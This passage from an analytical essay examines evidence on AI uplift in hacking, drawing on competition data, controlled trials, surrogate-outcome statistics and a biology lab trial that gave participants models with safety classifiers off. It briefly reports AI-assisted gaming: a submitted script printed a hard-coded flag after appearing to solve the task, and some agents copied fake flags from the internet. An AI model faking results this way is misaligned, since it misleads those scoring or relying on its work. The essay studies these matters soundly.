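| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | About 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 8. These average 5, although AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Among NeuroGrid teams that finished at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%. Multiplying each figure by the share of that group's active teams that finished at least one challenge gives about 20% and 7% for all active teams, a ratio of 2.7.

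The solve-rate ratio also has a lower maximum among strong teams. If the best human-only teams solved 55% of the challenges, an AI team that solved every challenge would solve only 1.8 times as many. The top human-only team in fact solved all 36, and the top AI team solved 32.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Hack The Box's report describes them as 43% faster. The discrepancy may come from a Hack The Box press release that described lower-performing AI teams as 12.5% slower. The report is the fuller account, but the meaning of its 43% figure depends on how Hack The Box measured time.

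### When the clock started

For each NeuroGrid challenge, Hack The Box took the median solve time among the teams that solved it, but it does not state when the clock started. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, which the company published about a different series of competitions, counts minutes from the start of the event. If Hack The Box did the same for NeuroGrid, a team that slept for eight hours, spent four hours on other challenges and then solved one in 20 minutes would have a solve time of more than 12 hours for that challenge.

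Measuring solve times from the start of the event also favors teams that work on many challenges at once. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering the AI event alone, spreading the 36 challenges across six machines and finishing fifth. Suppose every challenge takes a person or an agent exactly one hour. A human-only team that does the 36 challenges one after another, without sleeping, finishes one an hour, with a median solve time of 18.5 hours. Six agents working in parallel finish six an hour, with a median of 3.5 hours. The AI team looks more than five times faster, although its agents took just as long on each challenge.

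The comparison could reverse if time were instead measured from when a team opened each challenge. An AI team that opened all 36 at the beginning would still have a median of 3.5 hours, while the human-only team would have a median of one hour if it opened each challenge only when it was ready to work on it.

Solve times can also depend on a competitor's budget. To save money, 0ca started with a free model and did not try OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.1 until the last day, when Codex solved two hard and two medium challenges. The recorded times for those four challenges would be late even if Codex solved them quickly.

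Only teams that solved a challenge have a solve time, so comparing these times introduces the bias described earlier. On the very easy challenges, the average solve rate was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams, so the AI data probably include times from more weak teams. This could make AI look slower than it was.

The figure of 4.1 for the top 5% may also be based on very few teams. If Hack The Box calculated the percentiles separately for each group, the top 5% contained six AI teams and 48 human-only teams.

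### Solve times over several years

Changes over time provide another kind of evidence, which can be used without knowing which teams used AI. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of records from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab that drew 14,286 participants in 2026. The platform kept flag submissions, including wrong ones, and logs of how participants interacted with the challenges, but it did not record which tools they used.

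Kearns and colleagues measured the time from the start of the competition to the first solve of each hard challenge. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2026. The median fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 in 2026.

These are the fastest team's times, so they are weak evidence about a typical team. If only one team in 1,000 could solve a hard challenge within five minutes, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 2,978 teams in 2026 would do so. A few people with good agents could therefore have produced the whole drop in the fastest times.

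The change went well beyond the fastest teams. The average solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to over 18% in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one of these challenges, compared with 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. Of the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth, 18% finished within 24 hours, up from none in 2025.

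Kearns and colleagues conclude that AI is the most plausible main cause. They argue that the challenges had not become easier, and that leaked answers would have produced later bursts of solves among weaker teams. The suddenness and timing of the change support their conclusion. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that many players noticed a jump in performance in January and February 2026. But the claim that the challenges had not become easier rests on the organisers' judgement. A better check would be to have a supervised group attempt challenges from both years without AI.

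Their argument against a stronger intake as the explanation is less convincing. They point out that newcomers did better while returning participants improved less. The share of returning participants who raised their percentile rank was 84% among those who returned before AI tools were widely available and 41% among those who returned after 2023. But a percentile rank depends on how everyone else performs, so if stronger newcomers arrived for any reason, returning participants would find it harder to move up even if their own skills improved as much as before.

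Hack The Box's annual competition for business teams shows a similar shift. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. The company acknowledges that the challenges, entrants and tools all changed, so the cause cannot be isolated from the data.

The median time over all solves can fall even when no team gets faster. Suppose one team solves five challenges, at hours 2, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the median is 20 hours. If the team repeats those times the next year and two new teams each solve only one easy challenge, at hour 2, the median drops to 10 hours.

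### Records of how people worked with AI

Two smaller studies recorded what teams did with AI, which solve times don't show. Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM, saved 168 chat logs during their 24-hour campus competition. Before it began, 80% of the 41 participants said they expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but participants most often gave it whole tasks with an instruction such as "solve this".

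Participants usually acted on the AI's suggestions within seconds, but this did not always lead to progress. The challenges' author reviewed a selection of the logs and found that people with little hacking expertise kept pursuing approaches that could not work. Participants with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with low AI expertise. Every participant had the assistant, so these results don't show whether AI made them faster.

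Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges. The best agent scored enough for second place in about four hours of running time, which they report was about a fifth of the time the human teams needed. But the two times were measured differently. For the agents, they added up the time spent on each challenge, counting the full time limit for failures. For the human teams, they counted the hours since the competition began. Those hours included meals and sleep, but teammates could also work on several challenges at once.

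The competition described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, which covered North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India, had stricter rules about evidence. In its standard track in 2025, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges with AI and had to submit their complete conversations or their agents' action logs. Reviewers rejected a flag if these records did not show how the team had found it. In one rejected submission, a script correctly worked through the mathematics of a cryptography challenge but then printed a hard-coded flag. An ordinary scoreboard would have accepted that flag and recorded a solve time.

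The 17 teams that directed an AI step by step solved an average of 2.7 challenges. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both approaches averaged 7.7. The study compares the number of solves rather than speed, which the organisers stopped scoring after 2023.

In the logs, conversations averaged about two rounds of messages when people depended on the AI and about ten when they reasoned alongside it. The study doesn't report how often each kind led to a flag, so the shorter conversations are not evidence of faster work.

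The averages also leave out the 16 of 38 teams that had no valid solve. If all 16 had directed an AI step by step, the average for that approach would have been about 1.4 rather than 2.7. According to the study, teams that used more autonomy probably also had more experience and engineering skill, so their higher averages do not show that autonomy caused more solves. The organisers also gave bonus credit for autonomous systems, which may have attracted the teams best able to build them.

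### Who uses AI, and who admits it

Self-selection is the central weakness of all these comparisons. NeuroGrid's AI teams had to connect an agent to the platform, which probably discouraged casual entrants. The human-only event had no similar barrier, so someone could join, open one challenge and leave. Some of the gap between 73% and 46% may therefore reflect the AI teams' greater commitment rather than their use of AI.

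At Hack The Box's 2026 business competition, strong teams were the most likely to bring AI agents. Entrants registered 93 agent accounts across 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25. Comparing teams with and without these accounts would therefore credit the AI with skills that the people already had. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but that share doesn't measure how much AI contributed, because a person can submit a flag that an agent found.

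Undeclared AI use reduces the measured difference between the groups. Suppose AI raises a team's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 40%, and 30% of the supposedly human-only teams use it. Those supposedly human-only teams will have an overall solve rate of 26%, so AI will appear to multiply the solve rate by about 1.5 instead of 2.

Some organisers underestimate how much language models can help competitors. Before a university competition for beginners, the organisers told Macaulay and colleagues that language models weren't much help and that the competition needed no AI policy. An agent the researchers built and ran afterwards solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes.

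Platform logs reveal the use of AI agents only when competitors are careless. Kearns and colleagues saw wrong flags submitted faster than a person could manage, and some participants admitted that their agents had copied fake flags from the internet. But someone who lets an agent work privately and then pastes in one correct flag looks like any other competitor in the logs.

### Why the trials found a different pattern

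The competitions and the controlled trials both suggest that AI helps people complete more, with the largest relative gains among weaker participants. But NeuroGrid's speed advantage was largest among top teams, while novices had the larger estimated speed gains in both the Meta and RAND trials. Neither trial's speed results were statistically significant.

Much of this difference could come from how the researchers defined skill. Meta and RAND classified people before they started, while Hack The Box grouped teams by their final rank, which AI can change. Suppose 100 AI teams have equally skilled members, but ten have agents that make them four times faster and the other 90 gain nothing. If speed improves a team's rank, those ten will fill the top 10%. Comparing them with the top human-only teams would then seem to show that AI helps skilled people most, even though the difference came entirely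 from the agents.

The tools also differed, since RAND's participants had only chatbots, while NeuroGrid's teams could leave several agents running. Timing explains less of the difference, because NeuroGrid took place during the RAND trial. Timing matters more for picoCTF, whose sudden change in 2026 fits Sperisen and colleagues' finding that AI agents had become far more capable by April of that year.

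Long competitions can also show an early lead fading, which a one-hour trial would miss. Anthropic entered its Claude model in a 2025 competition with about 180 teams. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Competitors also choose their own tools and often pay for them, as real attackers do, while a trial usually assigns a model that participants might not have chosen. Competition records are therefore useful evidence of what motivated people achieve with the tools they prefer. They are much weaker evidence of how much of that achievement is due to AI, and adding more teams does not remove self-selection bias.

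Organisers could reduce that bias by offering free AI credits to a randomly chosen half of the teams and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Many teams would use AI anyway, which would shrink the measured effect. If the offer raised AI use from 60% to 80% of teams, it would change the behaviour of only one team in five, so the measured effect would be about a fifth of its full size. Detecting it would take about 25 times as many teams, or 2,500 for a comparison that normally needed 100. That is impractical for most trials, but more teams than that entered picoCTF in 2026.

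## Whether partial progress predicts a completed intrusion

A trial may show clearly that AI helps more people gain a foothold, yet record too few flags to show whether more people complete an intrusion. Treating the extra footholds as evidence of extra intrusions makes the foothold a *surrogate outcome*, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier or quicker to observe. Medical researchers have studied for decades when it is safe to rely on surrogates, because doctors can see whether a tumour has shrunk years before they know how long the patient will live.

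### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the best-known standard in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that a surrogate meets this standard if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. For a milestone M, a flag F and a study arm Z, capturing the whole effect means roughly that:

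P(F | M, Z) = P(F | M)

Once we know whether someone gained a foothold, learning whether they had AI should not change our estimate of their chance of capturing the flag.

Checking only that the milestone predicts the flag isn't enough, as the table below shows. It compares a control arm with three invented AI systems, each tested on 100 similar people. All three systems double the number of footholds.

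| Arm | Footholds | Flags | Flags per foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| AI that brings in people who can finish | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| AI that brings in people who can't finish | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| AI that also misleads people after the foothold | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Nobody in any arm captures the flag without a foothold, so the foothold is a strong predictor throughout. For example, if we combine the control arm with the arm whose AI gives footholds to people who can't finish, 20 of the 60 people with a foothold capture the flag and none of the other 140 do. Yet that AI doesn't change the number of people who capture the flag. The same increase in footholds can come with twice as many flags, the same number, or fewer.

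Only the AI that brings in people who can finish meets Prentice's condition, because footholds lead to flags as often with that AI as in the control arm. Researchers would struggle to check this in a real trial, since even the difference between 50% of 20 people and 25% of 40 would narrowly miss statistical significance. The rates in the two arms could also match by coincidence if AI brought in weaker people but helped everyone with privilege escalation. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

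The last row of the table is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) gives three possible causes of the paradox, all of which could arise in a hacking trial. The treatment may have a separate harmful effect, as when an AI helps someone break in and then suggests a command that crashes the target. Some other factor, such as skill, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom that doesn't change the outcome, as when AI gives a foothold to someone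 who doesn't know what to do next.

### Why researchers need many trials

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that people who do well on the surrogate tend to do well on the true outcome. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the true outcome. Researchers can show the individual-level link with a single set of logs, but they need several trials to establish the trial-level link.

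In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those who had no detectable cancer left after drug treatment had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of those who did. But a drug's success in clearing tumours barely predicted its effect on these later events. The trial-level R², the share of the variation in long-term effects that the effects on the surrogate account for, was only 0.03.

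A surrogate outcome can predict the final outcome well. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. But a surrogate can become less reliable as other treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, R² was 0.98 in an analysis of ten trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues cite this drop as an example of what can happen when more treatments become available after doctors observe the surrogate.

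Researchers who study cyber uplift could face the same problem. Even if they established in 2025 how often extra footholds led to extra flags among chatbot users, that rate might not apply to people whose agents can carry out the later steps without help.

### AI models that complete steps but not tasks

Tests of AI models working alone provide some direct comparisons of partial and full success. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers four models that anyone can download, including its own Code World Model, which writes and analyses software. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes to break into each of ten Hack The Box machines. Meta also ran the models on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

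| Model | Average share of steps completed | Machines fully compromised | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 53.7% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.9% | 0 of 10 | 11 of 40 |
| Code World Model | 41.0% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 |

A model could score 54% without getting halfway into a machine on its own. Meta told the models what kinds of weakness were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, it received the correct result and moved on to the next. A model that failed the second of six steps could still earn credit for the last four, although without help it might have stopped after the first. Meta also used the best of the ten attempts on each machine.

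A series of moderately hard steps could explain the zeros just as well as one especially hard step that stopped every model, and the averages don't show which occurred. Suppose each machine had six steps and a model had a 54% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all six would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%, and the chance of compromising none of the ten machines would be about 78%. Completion rates for each step would help to distinguish the two explanations.

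The two kinds of score also rank the models differently. Llama 4 Maverick completed the largest share of steps on the machines but solved the fewest Cybench tasks. The difference in ranking may partly reflect the different tasks, and Meta observed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a solution to a Cybench task without carrying it out. The models were also fairly weak, since the agents in RAND's retest had completed whole attack chains a month before Meta published its report.

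An older study, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), compared partial and full success on the same tasks. It introduced the 40 tasks and tested eight models on them, once with guidance and once without. Without guidance, a model received only the task and could take up to 15 actions. With guidance, it answered a series of questions, the last of which had the flag as its answer, and could take up to five actions on each. Its partial score was the share of these questions it answered correctly.

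| Model | Questions answered, with guidance | Flags, with guidance | Flags, without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest partial score, but without guidance it solved only four tasks, compared with seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be partly because the partial score came from runs in which models had more information and often more actions. In one task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a flaw. The next question included the file's name, and GPT-4o answered it and all the later ones, including the one about the flag. It scored four out of five, although it might never have found the file unaided.

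Guidance can't be the whole explanation, though, because partial and full success didn't match within the guided runs either. GPT-4o answered far fewer of the questions than o1-preview but captured seven flags to o1-preview's four.

These three-task gaps could be due to chance, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Across all eight models, the correlation between the partial score and unguided flags was about 0.76. The partial score was therefore a reasonable guide to which models were generally stronger, but a poor way to choose between the best ones. It also can't show whether a change that raises a model's partial score will help it capture more flags.

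### The closest precedent, in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial in the summer of 2025 is the best human example of model access affecting partial and full success in different directions. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

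The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −10 to 7 percentage points, which rules out the gain of almost 22 points that the researchers had planned for, but not a doubling of such a low rate. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, takes the result as some evidence against a large effect. This is reasonable if "large" refers to percentage points.

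Each task also had a milestone that the researchers registered in advance. The table compares AI's apparent effect on the milestones with its effect on full success. None of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone.

| Task | Milestone, without AI | Milestone, with AI | Full success, without AI | Full success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
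| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

For growing cells, the milestone was a good guide to completion. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner by the restricted mean. For assembling DNA, more AI users reached the milestone but fewer finished the task. Of those who reached it, 12 of 22 AI users finished, compared with 14 of 18 people without AI. We would expect this if AI helped some people reach the milestone who then couldn't finish, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

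The virus production task has a different problem: its milestone wasn't a necessary step. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded but only ten reached the milestone. The researchers measured the milestone by how many cells took up the DNA and success by how much virus the cells produced, and someone could evidently produce enough virus without enough cells taking up the DNA.

Full success at assembling DNA was also the only one of the 22 smaller steps where AI users were not ahead. They asked for their first DNA materials sooner than people without AI, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues argue that the early gains would still matter if people who reach later steps are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial didn't follow anyone beyond eight weeks.

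### What the reanalysis found

RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio analysed the AI arm's transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that one milestone in the DNA task had given credit to people who were on the wrong track (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them. According to the original data, 56 AI users requested the correct materials and 12 of them succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on work.

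But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were correct. Just 29 people used a workable combination of pieces and method in their last attempt, according to the notebooks. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 27 might have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan.

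Researchers running a hacking trial would make the same mistake if they credited participants with identifying a weakness because a chatbot's list of 20 suggestions included the correct one. They would wrongly conclude that participants struggled to exploit the weakness, when the participants had never picked it out from the list.

The reanalysis also weakens the view that a lack of practical skill was an unavoidable barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that the 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes and handled poor prompts better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. But the figures on DNA choices cover only the AI arm, so they don't show how much better AI users would have done than people without AI.

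### What carries over to hacking

The laboratory trial shows that AI can appear to help at nearly every step while completion barely changes, and that the result can depend on which intermediate state researchers choose to measure. Both problems can arise in any task with several stages, including an intrusion.

The reasons for failure may apply less to hacking. Laboratory participants had to handle cells and equipment, and people in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. In hacking, the equivalent hands-on work is typing commands, which an agent can do itself. It can also see an error within seconds and try again, whereas a failed laboratory step may take days to repeat. Early progress might therefore lead to completion more often in hacking.

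On the other hand, a failed attempt on a real network, unlike a failed experiment with cells, may alert someone who then closes the route. Most hacking trials leave out this response, so even capturing a flag is only a surrogate for a successful attack on a defended organisation.

Forecasters made a similar allowance in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they predicted a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The prediction concerns a hypothetical result, but it suggests that they expected much of the measured uplift not to carry over into real harm.

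### The case that early gains matter

Trials end at a fixed time, but real attackers can often keep going. Omar, who gained a foothold with ten minutes left, might well have obtained administrator access with another day.

An attacker with a foothold could also ask a more skilled partner to finish the intrusion, pay for help, or sell the access. If buyers exist, gaining the foothold completes this attacker's part of the crime, so researchers would have good reason to treat it as an outcome in its own right and not just as a surrogate.

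Attackers can also often choose among many targets. A person who can reliably gain footholds but rarely escalate privileges might try 50 organisations and succeed at the one with the weakest internal security. The next generation of AI tools may also be able to help with a later stage that today's tools can't, as happened with RAND's harder chains.

This argument holds only if people failed because they lacked time, help or a better tool. If they failed because they didn't understand what to do, extra hours might add little. More time would also help people without AI, who could still reach the early milestones they had missed. AI might then only speed up intrusions, without increasing the number of people who complete one.

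### The case that the hardest step decides

An intrusion fails if any necessary step fails. If nobody in a group can escalate privileges, doubling the number of footholds does not give anyone administrator access. For example, no model could solve the hardest Cybench task in 2024, even with guidance that pointed to the necessary technique. The fastest human team took almost 25 hours to solve it.

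Early gains can still lead to more completed intrusions when a later step is hard. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task. Half find the vulnerable service, half of those gain a foothold, and 4% of those capture the flag, so ten people complete the intrusion. If AI helps everyone find the service, and the people who needed that help do as well on the later steps as the rest, 20 people will complete it, even though the last step is as hard as before.

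Early gains fail to increase completed intrusions only if the people AI helps through the early steps can't complete the later ones. This is quite plausible for novices, since someone who needs AI to find a service will probably struggle more with every later step. RAND's onboarding finding would be less worrying if AI mainly brought in people like this. A trial can also have high statistical power to detect early gains even when AI produces no extra intrusions, so a very small p-value for an early milestone doesn't count against the bottleneck argument.

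The presence of defenders strengthens the argument. Each hour an intruder spends on a monitored network gives defenders another chance to notice, so some real attackers may have less time than trial participants. A person who gains a foothold and then spends two days trying commands at random could be worse off than one who never got in.

The disagreement is therefore about how often people who reach a milestone only because of AI go on to finish under conditions like those attackers face. Neither the existing hacking trials nor the laboratory trial had enough completions to estimate that rate well.

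### How to test the two views

Longer sessions would test whether time was the main obstacle to finishing. Suppose that after four hours, 20 of 100 control participants and 40 of 100 AI users have a foothold but no flag. If each of these 60 people had a 5% chance of getting the flag in each additional hour, about 13 controls and 26 AI users would have it after 20 more hours. If the later steps were beyond their ability, both numbers would stay near zero. Researchers would also have to count people who gained a foothold during the extra hours, to see whether the control group caught up.

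Researchers could also give a foothold to a randomly chosen group who work without AI. This would show how much a foothold helps people who wouldn't have gained one alone. In the invented control arm above, 20 of 100 people gained a foothold and ten captured the flag. Suppose that 18 people capture the flag in a similar group of 100 who all start with a foothold. If ten of them are among the 20 who would have gained a foothold alone, the other eight come from the remaining 80, a success rate of 10%.

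That rate is a much better predictor than the 50% seen among people who earned their own footholds. If AI produces 20 additional footholds per 100 people, we would expect about two additional flags, not ten. The true number could be somewhat higher, because people who get a foothold only with AI may be more capable than the average person without one, and AI may also help them after they get in. It could also be lower, because they would have less of the session left than people who start with a foothold. A study would need about 290 people per group to detect the difference between 10% and 18% with 80% power.

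The most direct test is to compare effects on milestones with effects on completion across many trials, as cancer researchers do. Across the four laboratory tasks in the earlier table, the effect on the milestone accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the effect on success. But four imprecise results from the same participants can't establish whether the true relationship is weak or strong.

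With enough trials, researchers could calculate what Weir and Taylor call the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting an effect on the true outcome. Suppose past trials showed that every ten extra footholds per 100 people came with three extra flags on average, and that predictions were usually within six flags of the result. An AI would then have to add more than 20 footholds per 100 people before researchers could confidently predict any increase in flags.

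Such a collection of trials would be expensive. METR (2026) put the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and said it took a team of four more than a year. A dozen such trials would cost about $23 million, although hacking trials should be cheaper because they need no laboratory. To save money, researchers could run many tasks of different difficulty within each trial, provided that enough people complete at least some of them. They would also need to repeat some trials as AI systems improve, because a new agent could change how often a foothold leads to a completed intrusion.
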